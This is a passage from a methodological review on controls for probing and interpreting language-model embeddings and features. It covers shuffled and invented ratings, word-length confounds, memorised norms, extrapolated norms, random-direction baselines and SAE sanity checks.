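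### Control tasks and selectivity

Some researchers build the control into a probe's score. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for this purpose in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label, such as an arbitrary part of speech, and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label, so a high score means the probe is flexible enough to memorise. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

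Tikhomirova and Wulff adapted the measure for their study of 58 word properties in ten models. Their control task was to predict shuffled values of the same property:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{perm}}$$

Subtracting the control score has a different effect for word ratings than for labelled text. In a text, the same word can occur in both the training and the test sentences, so memorising its label helps the probe, but in a list of ratings each word occurs only once, so memorising the training words doesn't help with the test words. A probe trained on shuffled ratings fits noise and scores below zero (−0.58 to −0.01 in this study), so subtracting its score raised every result instead of discounting memorisation.

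Selectivity, the $R^2$ for the real ratings minus the $R^2$ for shuffled ratings, can reward overfitting. Suppose a probe for concreteness has an $R^2$ of 0.50 for the real ratings and −0.02 for shuffled ratings at layer 10, and 0.45 and −0.30 at layer 20. Selectivity rises from 0.52 at layer 10 to 0.75 at layer 20, although the probe predicts the real ratings less well at layer 20.

The choice of measure affected which layers came out best. Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted their probes on random samples of 4,000 words from a list of 9,966, and scored them on held-out words at every layer. For the five encoders (models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once), the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by ordinary $R^2$, but only 7.41% by selectivity. The two measures differ only in the permuted score, so the whole drop comes from differences between layers in how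 badly the probes did on shuffled values. For the five decoders, which predict each next word from the words before it, the share was below 1% on both measures, so the finding that their late layers are poor places to read word properties is more secure.

The study also found that properties become available in a similar order across models. Frequency was easiest to read in early layers, while valence and concreteness peaked later. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared the average depth of each property across models, using embeddings averaged over 50 sentences. Every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.30, and some pairs of the same type exceeded 0.70. Leaving out frequency and another measure computed from texts did not change the correlations much.

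The permutation control supports the claim that the embeddings predict the properties of new words better than chance, but a clearly positive out-of-sample $R^2$ already shows that. The control doesn't show what the probe relies on. For example, a concreteness probe that relied entirely on word length would keep its full selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis does not fully separate overlapping properties such as frequency, familiarity and the age at which people learn a word.

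The order in which the properties peak is better evidence on this point than selectivity. If the concreteness probes had relied only on frequency, concreteness should have peaked at about the same depth as frequency. Word length could still explain some of the scores, because it is not among the 58 properties and so its depth can't be compared with theirs.

### Matching words by length or class

A researcher can control for word length by shuffling the ratings only among words with the same number of letters. The shuffled ratings keep whatever correlation length produces, and the real feature has to show a stronger one. The same method works for word class, by shuffling ratings separately among nouns and among verbs.

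Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) used a version of this control in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, which tested whether models trained only on images, without captions, group written words by meaning. They showed the models pictures of 384 written nouns from six categories, such as animals and foods, and measured what share of each noun's ten nearest neighbours came from its own category. They then shuffled the category labels 2,000 times within three bands of word length. The largest model, DINOv3-7B, scored 0.308 with the real labels, compared with 0.164 for guessing, and this was higher than its score under any of the shuffles.

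An untrained network also did significantly better than the shuffles, with a score of 0.183. Because it had learned nothing, the grouping must have come from how the words look. Nouns for people, for example, often end in "-er", so they look alike even when length is held constant. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore also compared the trained models with the untrained network, and DINOv3-7B still scored well above it. An untrained network is a useful addition to shuffling because it can respond to any chance similarity in spelling, including ones the researchers haven't thought of.

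They used exact matching to test a different question, whether vision models and text models agree about which words are similar. They shuffled words only among others of the same length. In every comparison, including those with the untrained network, agreement was higher than in all 1,000 shuffles. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that this control accounts for length but not for every other similarity in the words' forms.

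Letter count can also compete directly with the model's feature. The simplest comparison is between their two correlations with the ratings. A more informative one is the partial correlation, which measures how closely a feature $f$ follows the ratings $x$ after accounting for letter count $L$:

$$r_{fx \cdot L} = \frac{r_{fx} - r_{fL}\, r_{xL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fL}^2)(1 - r_{xL}^2)}}$$

With several form variables, a researcher can fit one regression on those variables alone and another that adds the model's feature, then report how much $R^2$ rises. Kolling and colleagues did something similar when they used their models' ratings to predict brain activity. They were concerned that some attributes are associated with a word class, as motion is with verbs, so they controlled for parts of speech and two measures of sentence structure. The ratings still added predictive power. But they did not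 control for word length or frequency, and they say that such features remain to be tested.

Controlling for form variables rules out only the causes that the researcher has measured. If a researcher adjusts only for length, a word's ending, its origin or the age at which people learn it can still produce a correlation, except to the extent that these are correlated with length.

### Replacing the ratings

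Invented ratings test whether an analysis would also succeed on a quality that doesn't exist. They need to share the properties that make the real ratings easy to predict. Near-synonyms should get similar values, as neighbouring places did in Kelly's noise, and the values should have the same spread and skew as the real ratings. If a probe predicts the invented ratings almost as well as the real ones, as one did with letter-count differences in Herasimchyk and colleagues' experiment, a high score on the real ratings is weak evidence that the probe found the quality people rated.

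The choice of invented scale determines what the control can detect. Smooth noise shows how well a probe can predict any scale on which similar words get similar values. It has no systematic link to word length, so it won't expose a reliance on length, but a scale calculated from letters will. Smooth noise can also acquire some meaning by accident. If "joy" and "delight" must get similar values, and so must "grief" and "sorrow", some random scales will place the pleasant words at one end and the unpleasant words at the other. A researcher should therefore generate many scales and look at the whole range of scores.

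The wrong-scale control uses real ratings of another quality. Hollowell, for example, took the emotion component that followed valence and checked it against arousal ratings. This is the strictest of these controls in one respect, because two human scales can cover the same words, reflect similar habits among the raters and often have the same links with word length, frequency and word class.

A low correlation with the wrong scale is not always the right thing to expect. If a feature follows scale $x$ and nothing else, its correlation with another scale $y$ should be

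$$r_{fy} = r_{fx}\, r_{xy}$$

A pure concreteness feature that correlates with concreteness at 0.7 should correlate with imageability at 0.64, because the two Glasgow scales correlate at 0.91. Telling 0.70 from 0.64 requires a large sample of words. Valence and dominance are easier to separate, since a pure valence feature that correlates with valence at 0.7 should correlate with dominance at only 0.48. People's dominance ratings are also noisier than their valence ratings, so even a feature that followed both qualities equally well would correlate slightly less with dominance.

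A feature can pass this control and still encode something narrower than its label. For example, Chlapanis and colleagues' feature for edible things might pass even if someone labeled it a taste feature.

### A word-length feature under each control

Suppose a feature responds to short words, and only word length connects it to concreteness. Across 5,000 words, the feature correlates with letter count at −0.9, and letter count correlates with concreteness ratings at −0.4. The feature therefore correlates with concreteness ratings at 0.36, the product of the two, and a researcher who finds this correlation mistakenly calls it a concreteness feature.

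The table shows the absolute correlation each control would produce. For random numbers, fully shuffled ratings and smooth invented ratings, it gives the value that one correlation in twenty would exceed by chance.

| Control | Correlation | Exposes the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.03 | No |
| Ratings shuffled among all words | 0.03 | No |
| Random directions, with one dominant direction in the model | 0.34 (median) | Yes |
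| Ratings shuffled within three length bands | 0.29 (average) | No |
| Ratings shuffled among words of equal length | 0.36 (average) | Yes |
| Letter count in place of the feature | 0.40 | Yes |
| Smooth invented ratings | 0.04 | No |
| Letter count in place of the ratings | 0.90 | Yes |
| Wrong scale: valence | 0.09 | No |
| Wrong scale: age at which people learn the word | 0.52 | Yes |

In the earlier example, where half of the variance lies along one direction, about 45% of random directions would correlate with concreteness at 0.36 or more, so the feature would not stand out. If the embeddings varied equally in 1,000 directions, almost no random direction would correlate that strongly, and the feature would pass this control.

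Shuffling within length bands fails because words in the same band still differ in length. If lengths roughly follow a normal distribution, dividing the words into three equal bands accounts for only 79% of the variance in length. Shuffling within the bands therefore preserves only 79% of the correlation, or 0.29, so the feature appears to contain something beyond length. Shuffling within word classes would probably fail too, since Reilly and colleagues found that longer words were less imageable even among nouns.

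The result for smooth ratings assumes families of ten near-synonyms, within which the invented ratings correlate at 0.7 and the feature at 0.1. The table also assumes that valence correlates with letter count at 0.1. A researcher who tried only valence would conclude that the feature was specific to concreteness.

The age at which people learn a word is a much better choice of wrong scale, because it correlates with word length at 0.58 in Reilly and colleagues' nouns. The feature should therefore correlate with age of learning at 0.52. If concreteness is related to age of learning as closely as imageability is in those nouns (−0.67), a pure concreteness feature would reach a correlation of only 0.24.

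Partial correlation reduces the feature's correlation of 0.36 to exactly zero if the researcher adjusts for letter count. If the researcher instead adjusts for the number of speech sounds, which correlates with letter count at 0.9, a partial correlation of about 0.125 remains. With 5,000 words, that is far too large to be due to chance, and it could easily be mistaken for a small but real concreteness effect.

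Partial correlation also helps avoid dismissing real features. A noisy feature that does follow concreteness might again correlate with the ratings at 0.36, and be related to length only through concreteness. Letter count still has the higher correlation, at 0.40, so comparing the two correlations can't distinguish this feature from the length feature. After adjusting for letter count, however, this feature still correlates with the ratings at 0.33.

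## Experiments with invented ratings and invented spellings

The letter-count experiment is one of several controls that Herasimchyk and colleagues ran on a common method for studying embeddings. Some of the high scores they found for invented data have simple statistical explanations. These explanations weaken the case against the method, but they also show that some popular ways of scoring it are unreliable.

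### Predicting invented data from BERT

Herasimchyk and colleagues began by reproducing experiments by Chersoni and colleagues and experiments from *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023). Both groups had trained regressions to predict human data from embeddings and used the predictions to interpret the embeddings. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted the McRae and Buchanan property lists and 62 of Binder's 65 attributes (the other three had missing values) from each word's input embedding in BERT. They held out a tenth of the words at a time for testing.

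They then replaced the human data with invented data and ran the same analysis. The table gives the scores for partial least squares. A small neural network scored about the same. The figures in brackets come from a separate test in which the regression used the target data as its input, predicting the McRae lists, for example, from the McRae lists themselves.

| Data to predict | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (ρ) |
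|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.90) |
| Shuffled data | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.30 (0.59) |
| Random numbers | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.52) |
| Letter-count differences | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.73) |

Herasimchyk and colleagues call the bracketed figures upper bounds. They conclude that the scores depend more on these bounds than on any knowledge the embeddings share with the human data.

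Partial least squares can't reproduce the McRae property table even when its input is the same table. A program that copied its input could list ten correct properties for a typical noun, which has 13.4, and would score an F1 of about 0.85. Partial least squares can't copy, because it first reduces the 2,526 properties to 25 combinations. It also can't learn a property that never occurs in the training words, and 67% of the properties, accounting for about 23% of all noun–property pairs, belong to only one noun.

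The 0.27 is therefore a limit on this regression, not on what the embeddings contain. Herasimchyk and colleagues are right that nobody should compare the 0.25 for McRae with the 0.18 for Buchanan, since the two datasets have different limits. The regression did almost as well with BERT's embeddings as with the answers, so the embeddings seem to contain most of what 25 combinations can capture about these properties.

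The scores of 0.01 for random numbers on the McRae and Buchanan lists mean very little. Filling the McRae table with random numbers gives every noun a positive value for all 2,526 properties. If the scoring treats each positive value as a listed property, even a perfect list of ten covers a tiny fraction of them, and F1 can't exceed

$$\frac{2 \times 10}{10 + 2526} \approx 0.008$$

The bracketed scores are also 0.01, which fits this explanation. Letter-count differences have the same problem, because they are rarely zero. Only the Binder column shows whether the regression could predict these two kinds of invented data.

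Shuffling is a better control for the property lists. Herasimchyk and colleagues gave each noun as many random properties as it had real ones, so most of the table stayed empty. The regression scored 0.10 on the shuffled McRae lists, and the researchers conclude that even random properties are partly predictable when a table is this sparse.

The F1 of 0.10 most likely arose because common properties stayed common after the shuffle. A regression could then predict the ten most common properties for every noun, without using any information about individual nouns. It would score 0.10 if those ten properties applied to an average of 63 of the 541 nouns each, which is plausible. Sparsity alone can't explain the score. If each noun's properties were drawn evenly from all 2,526, ten guesses would include only 0.05 correct ones on average, and F1 would be about 0.005.

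If so, information about how common each property is would be enough to score 0.10. That score corresponds to 1.2 correct properties out of ten, compared with 2.9 for the human data. The difference of 1.7 must come from information about the particular nouns.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, interprets these results much more strongly. It says the shuffled data reached "nearly the same scores" as the human data, but its table gives 0.10 for the shuffled data and 0.25 for the human data on McRae. It also describes the shuffled tables as preserving only the sparsity and the range of values, but tables that preserved only those would not produce a score of 0.10.

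In another experiment on the McRae lists, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the category labels. For example, the labels for "raven" (bird, animal and scavenger) might become "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This surprised them because embeddings are known to reflect categories well.

However, the score could not have fallen very far. Even if every noun had three category labels, more than ten of its 13.4 properties would still be correct. The regression also always lists ten properties, so when "bird" drops off the list for "raven", another property takes its place and may well be correct. A more sensitive test would score the category labels separately. Predicting random labels as accurately as real ones would be a serious problem for the method, but an overall score of 0.23 doesn't show that the regression did so.

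### Why letter counts were easy to predict

The Binder result is harder to dismiss because the regression predicted the difference in length between a word and an attribute's name almost as well as it predicted the human ratings. The paper's text gives the letter-count score as 0.73 and reports that it does not differ significantly from 0.74. The paper's table, however, lists that score as 0.71 and gives 0.73 as the score for predicting the letter counts from themselves.

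Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the score is high because so many attributes share a rank. Many do, since nearly half of Binder's attribute names have four or five letters, but ties alone shouldn't produce a high correlation.

A better explanation depends on whether ρ was calculated across the attributes of each word or across the words. The paper does not state this outright, but it describes the measure as comparing "feature rankings", which suggests the rankings within each word. The score of 0.30 for shuffled data also suggests this, because shuffled ratings have no connection to particular words and a correlation across words should therefore be close to zero.

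If ρ compares attributes within a word, a regression can score well without knowing anything about the word. The names of the attributes never change, so an attribute with a long name has a large letter-count difference for most words. Three words and three of Binder's attributes are enough to show this:

| Word | Taste (5 letters) | Unpleasant (10) | Communication (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (3) | 2 | 7 | 10 |
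| love (4) | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| bicycle (7) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 1.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 |

Suppose a regression ignores the word and always predicts the averages in the bottom row. All three words have their smallest difference for "taste" and their largest for "communication", as the averages do, so the Spearman correlation within each word is exactly 1. But the regression can't distinguish long words from short ones. For "unpleasant", it predicts 5.3 for all three words, although the correct values are 7, 6 and 3.

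Averages do less well with the full set of attributes. The order of two attributes reverses once a word is longer than the midpoint between the lengths of their names. For "taste" and "communication", the midpoint is nine letters, so the order reverses for few words. For "pain" and "taste", it is 4.5, so the order differs even between "love" and "bicycle".

In a rough calculation with all 65 attribute names and words that average about six letters (standard deviation two), averages alone produce a within-word correlation of about 0.5, which is a large part of the 0.71 but not all of it. The comparison is only approximate, because an ordinary Spearman correlation for letter counts predicted from themselves should be close to 1, but Herasimchyk and colleagues report 0.73.

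The remainder probably comes from information about word length in the embeddings, for which there is separate evidence. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured neighbourhood accuracy. For each word, they found the ten words with the most similar predicted values and counted how many of these were among its ten nearest neighbours in the actual data. Predicting the same averages for every word doesn't improve this score, because all the words then have identical predicted values.

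On this measure, human ratings scored 0.56, letter counts 0.30, and both random numbers and shuffled ratings 0.19. Guessing would also score 0.19, because a test set had about 53 words and ten random picks from the other 52 would be right 19% of the time. Letter counts did better than guessing, so the embeddings must contain some information about word length. That information may come from the way BERT splits many rarer words into pieces, since rarer words tend to be longer.

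### What remains of the human-rating result

Guessing each attribute's average also raises the score for human ratings, which is probably why Chersoni and colleagues' random vectors scored 0.20 within words. Averages alone can score higher, because a regression on random vectors also adds noise. The regression's out-of-sample $R^2$ was −0.73, so the variance of the noise was about 0.73 times the variance of the ratings around their attribute averages.

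Let $a$ be the variance of the attribute averages, relative to the variance of the ratings around those averages. Treating Spearman correlations as if they were Pearson correlations, the score for random vectors should be about

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+1)(a+0.73)}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.20 gives $a \approx 0.21$. Without the noise, the correlation would be $\sqrt{a/(a+1)}$, or about 0.42. Someone could therefore reach a correlation of roughly 0.4 by memorising 62 averages and ignoring the words, compared with the 0.74 that Herasimchyk and colleagues found for human ratings.

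The same effect suggests how they shuffled the Binder ratings, which the paper doesn't explain. If they had moved each word's ratings to another word as a block, predicting the table from itself would still have scored 0.90, because only the order of the rows would have changed. If they had mixed up the attributes within each word, the attributes' averages would have become nearly equal and the score from BERT would have been close to zero. Shuffling each attribute separately among the words keeps the averages but breaks the links between attributes, which fits both the 0.30 from BERT and the 0.59 from the shuffled table itself.

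Knowing each attribute's average rating doesn't improve a correlation calculated across words. When Chersoni and colleagues correlated predicted and actual ratings one attribute at a time, the average correlation was 0.77 for a larger version of BERT and −0.01 for random vectors. They also compared each predicted set of 65 ratings with the 534 real sets. The correct word was among the ten most similar 76% of the time with BERT and 1% with random vectors.

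The letter-count control therefore undermines the within-word score much more than it undermines the claim that embeddings contain information about the ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues accept that the embeddings and the human ratings are geometrically similar, meaning that words close together in one space tend to be close together in the other, but they don't consider this knowledge of individual properties. They argue that categories could produce the similarity, since two animals share many properties and their names occur in similar contexts.

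The worry about shared causes is reasonable, but the experiments don't confirm it. A regression could predict a high taste rating for "egg" using only the fact that it is a food, and the same fact would place "egg" near "bread". Testing whether the embeddings contain anything more specific would require predicting taste ratings among foods only. Neighbourhood accuracy can't test this because it combines all the attributes into a single measure of similarity. The experiments show that a high score isn't enough evidence for knowledge of properties, but they don't show that the knowledge is absent.

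Comparing the same word in two contexts avoids some of these problems. Chronis and colleagues predicted property lists for "days" in "I spent a beautiful three days in London" and in "I spent three beautiful days in London". The predicted values for properties such as "measure" and "unit" were higher in the first sentence, as linguists would expect, because its unusual wording treats the three days as a single unit. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the average for "measure", and "days" has four letters in both sentences, so word length can't explain the difference. The sentences still differ in other ways, such as the word immediately before "days".

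### Invented words in place of misspellings

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) uses pairs like this to study the ratings that models give when asked. Its 70 pairs of short tweets differ only in the spelling of one word, such as "We're working on it" and "We're workin on it". They cover seven kinds of variation, including dropped letters, numbers in place of sounds ("2morrow") and typing errors ("certianly"). In the final data, 217 people born in the UK rated how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be.

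Tweets averaged 66.2 out of 100 for formality with standard spelling and 22.0 with non-standard spelling. People also judged the writers of the standard versions to be more careful and about 11 years older.

Nguyen and Rosseel then asked 12 language models the same questions, averaged each model's answers for each tweet, and correlated these averages with the human averages. When the models were given both versions of a tweet together, as the people had been, the average Spearman correlation across the three qualities was 0.845 for GPT-5 and 0.825 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

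Nguyen and Rosseel got a correlation of 0.717 from an artificial rater that used only one piece of information about each tweet, whether its spelling was standard. It gave each standard tweet a random score of 99 or 100 and each non-standard tweet a random score of 0 or 1. The correlations above may therefore reflect less agreement about how spelling affects people's impressions of a writer than they seem to.

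Such a high score is to be expected when a list consists of two very different halves. Suppose people rate every standard tweet above every non-standard one, and a model gets this right but ranks the tweets within each half at random. If ranks run from 0 to 1, they have a variance of $1/12$. The two halves have average ranks of 0.25 and 0.75, so the variance between the halves is $1/16$. The random order within the halves contributes nothing to the correlation, which is therefore

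$$\rho = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

Nguyen and Rosseel also ran a control with pseudowords, which are invented words that look like English. They replaced each non-standard spelling with a pseudoword based on the standard one, so that "doin" might become "biing" or "baing". They asked four models to rate the new pairs and compared the answers with people's ratings of the original tweets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached 0.783. The results for the other three models were similar:

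| Model | Ratings, real variants | Ratings, pseudowords | Differences, real variants | Differences, pseudowords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.524 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.277 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.211 | 0.027 |

The difference columns use the gap between the two ratings in each pair. People rated "See you tomorrow" 60.5 points more formal than "See you 2morrow", but "It will certainly help" only 41 points more formal than "It will certianly help". A model matches people on this measure if its gaps are larger for the same pairs.

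A correlation between the ratings themselves mostly measures whether a model distinguishes standard spelling from any other spelling. It also reflects the content of the tweets, because people find "It will certainly help" more formal than "Oh how cool" even when both have standard spelling. The pseudoword tweets keep that content, and the standard version in each pair doesn't change, which may be why the correlations for GPT-5 and Claude stayed slightly above 0.75.

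Subtracting the two ratings removes the effect of content and the average gap between standard and non-standard spelling, leaving how much a particular variant changes people's impressions. The match between models and people on this measure disappeared when pseudowords replaced the variants, so their agreement about the real variants can't come from a general dislike of odd spellings. For Gemma 2 9B, the ratings alone would have been very misleading, because replacing the variants with pseudowords lowered its score by only 0.005.

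Differences are also harder to predict because they are noisier. For formality, one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.787, but their differences correlated at only 0.394. GPT-5's 0.524 comes from averages over many answers, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures, but they suggest that a correlation of about 0.5 for differences is better than it sounds.

The correlation of 0.524 should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the 70 pairs belong to only seven kinds of variation, so they are not 70 independent observations. People and GPT-5 both gave letter swaps the smallest or nearly the smallest drops in formality (30 and 33 points) and much larger drops in carefulness (50 and 72 points), and a model could do fairly well by recognising typing errors and treating them all alike. Second, the agreement depended on GPT-5 seeing the tweets side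 by side. When it rated each tweet separately, the correlation between its rating differences and people's was only 0.166.

### Published ratings that models may remember

A model can also agree with human ratings because they were in its training data. Controls that use random numbers, shuffled ratings or letter counts would not detect this, since a model that has memorized the published concreteness ratings will outscore all of them. It would also pass a wrong-scale control, because it has memorized which ratings belong to which scale.

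There are hints that models have memorised human ratings, but little firm evidence. In their guide to using models for word ratings, Conde and colleagues describe a study that trained a model further on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn English words. The extra training barely improved the model's estimates, and they suggest that the dataset may already have been in its training data. For Spanish words, similar training improved the estimates until they agreed with human ratings as well as human ratings agree with each other. But, as they also point out, models are trained on far more English than Spanish text, so the model's estimates may already have been better for English words before the extra training.

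Researchers can search the training data of fully open models for the ratings. For commercial models, Conde and colleagues suggest using ratings published after the model's training cutoff, though outsiders can't verify that date. Some methods test whether a model has seen a particular text, but they can fail to detect text that it has seen.

In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) asked three GPT models to rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", for how familiar they are, how easy they are to picture or how easy they are to understand. They also recorded which of their human ratings were online before the models' training data ended. The models' ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings of how easy the English metaphors are to understand, and those ratings were not yet online.

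This is some evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it has a similar weakness to the tweet ratings. The dataset contains 48 metaphors, 48 literal statements and 48 anomalous ones, and the planned correlations covered all three kinds together, so a model could score well just by distinguishing the anomalous statements from the rest.

Their results for human responses are more convincing. The models' ratings predicted how quickly people judged whether metaphors made sense, and the size of an electrical brain response, about as well as human ratings did. The metaphors in these tests came from studies whose ratings had not been online either, so the models must have had some other information about them, although it could be as simple as how often the words occur together.

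*Assessing the Validity of LLM-Derived Psycholinguistic Measures* (Schepens, 2026) describes a cleaner design for word familiarity. It uses open models and first checks whether their training data exclude existing familiarity ratings. It then tests whether the models' estimates explain differences in German children's reading times beyond what word length and spelling explain, and compares the estimates with word frequencies. If a model that had never seen the ratings produced a positive result, memorisation of those ratings could not explain it.

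### Model-made ratings in place of human ones

Researchers increasingly use models to fill gaps in human norms. According to *Computational Estimation of Lexical Semantic Norms* (Snefjella and Blank, 2021), English speakers know about 40,000 words, but most qualities have human ratings for only 1,000 to 10,000 of them. By default, researchers leave the unrated words out of their analyses. A newer approach is to train a regression on the embeddings of the rated words and use it to predict ratings for the rest. Researchers call these predictions extrapolated norms. Some researchers instead ask a language model for the missing ratings.

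Testing a model feature against extrapolated norms is partly circular, because the norms were themselves calculated from embeddings. Suppose a linear regression predicts human ratings $x$ from embeddings, and its predictions $\hat{x}$ correlate with $x$ at $R$. Now take a feature $f$ that is a direction in the same embeddings. In the words used to fit the regression, its errors are uncorrelated with every such direction, so $f$ has the same covariance with $\hat{x}$ as with $x$. But the predictions vary less than the ratings do, by a factor of $R$. The correlation with the extrapolated norms is therefore

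$$r_{f\hat{x}} = \frac{r_{fx}}{R}$$

If $R$ is 0.8, a feature that correlates with human ratings at 0.4 will correlate with the extrapolated ratings at 0.5. If $R$ is 0.6, the second correlation rises to 0.67, so the inflation is greatest for the norms that are hardest to predict. The correlation is inflated by the same factor for a direction that tracks only word length as for one that tracks the quality people rated. The relation is only approximate for words outside the training set, but the same problem arises.

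Some models also tend to round the ratings they give when asked. Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers when estimating the age at which people learn words, even after training on ratings with decimals. Nguyen and Rosseel found that most of GPT-5's formality and carefulness ratings were multiples of five, and that the largest Llama model they tested used only multiples of ten for both. Rounding creates ties but doesn't necessarily favour any particular kind of word. Conde and colleagues also cite a more systematic error by GPT-4, which rated opposites as more similar in meaning than people do. They recommend using model ratings only to add to human datasets.

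Extrapolated norms can correlate highly with human ratings and still give the wrong answer in a later analysis. Snefjella and Blank warn that most analyses treat predicted ratings as if they were exact, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also found that the words without human ratings are not a random sample of the vocabulary, so leaving those words out can bias an analysis too.

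Snefjella and Blank illustrate the problem with a theory about how quickly people recognise words. Under this theory, usefulness should speed up responses to words for safe things and slow down responses to words for dangerous things. They tested it on response times from a large online experiment. When they used only words with human ratings for both qualities, the expected pattern was weak and not statistically significant. When they filled in each missing rating with a single prediction, the pattern reversed but was still not significant.

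They then used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis for each version and combines the results. This time the pattern matched the theory. This agreement doesn't prove that the third analysis is correct, but multiple imputation gave unbiased estimates in simulations, where Snefjella and Blank knew the true answer. Filling each gap with a single predicted rating is likely to distort the results here because predicted ratings are less extreme than real ones, and the theory makes its clearest predictions about words that are extreme on both scales.

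## Random baselines for features inside models

Researchers have also used random directions, and SAEs with some parts fixed at their random starting values, to test claims about features inside models. Several prominent claims have done badly on these tests, while a recent claim about a valence axis did well on most of them.

### Patterns in the sentences that activate BERT

A common way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this method on BERT base in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels, and ran them through the model. Each sentence's embedding was 768 numbers from the last layer.

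For unit 221, the top Quora sentences were all questions about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates, and those from the novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have labeled the unit confidently and probably wrongly.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a direction's top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for real units (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%). The patterns they found covered about seven of the ten sentences for both real units and random directions.

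With only random sentences as a control, the units would have seemed to have clear meanings. Comparing the units with random directions showed that almost any direction would have seemed just as meaningful.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours, which tend to share a topic or form. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has different sentences at its edge. On average, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

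They also found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a unit, and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. A steady rise or fall would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection it happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and tokens, and for 1.6% of pairs the frequency rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If the results in the four collections were independent, the rates within each one would imply only about 0.06%.

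BERT's space therefore contains directions that keep some of their meaning from one kind of text to another. But this analysis didn't compare the units with random directions, which might have done about as well, so it doesn't show that individual units are the right things to label.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the model's internal numbers $x$:

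$$z = f(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction (omitting a constant added at the end). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then retrained them with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights $W$ stayed fixed, so training could change which texts activate a feature only by adjusting the threshold.

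The table gives the results for one SAE design with about 160 features active at a time.

| Score | Fully trained | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Predicting a concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

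The concepts include the sentiment of a review and the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers copy feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

They also scored how well a short description of a feature predicts which texts activate it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, and a second copy of the model used them to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and the SAE with the nearly frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

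Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Their conclusion is reasonable, but their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each score and no single baseline comes close on all of them.

The nearly frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction $d_0$ can be written as

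$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $d_0$ and training can choose it freely. The final direction can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

More importantly, the description and concept scores depend only on the activities $z$, not on the decoder's directions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder, the encoder could still learn which texts should activate each feature. The frozen encoder is the better test for these scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on the description test. Its accuracy at predicting concepts was 0.64. That is 0.14 above guessing, which is still a lot for features with random encoder weights, though the trained SAE was 0.22 above.

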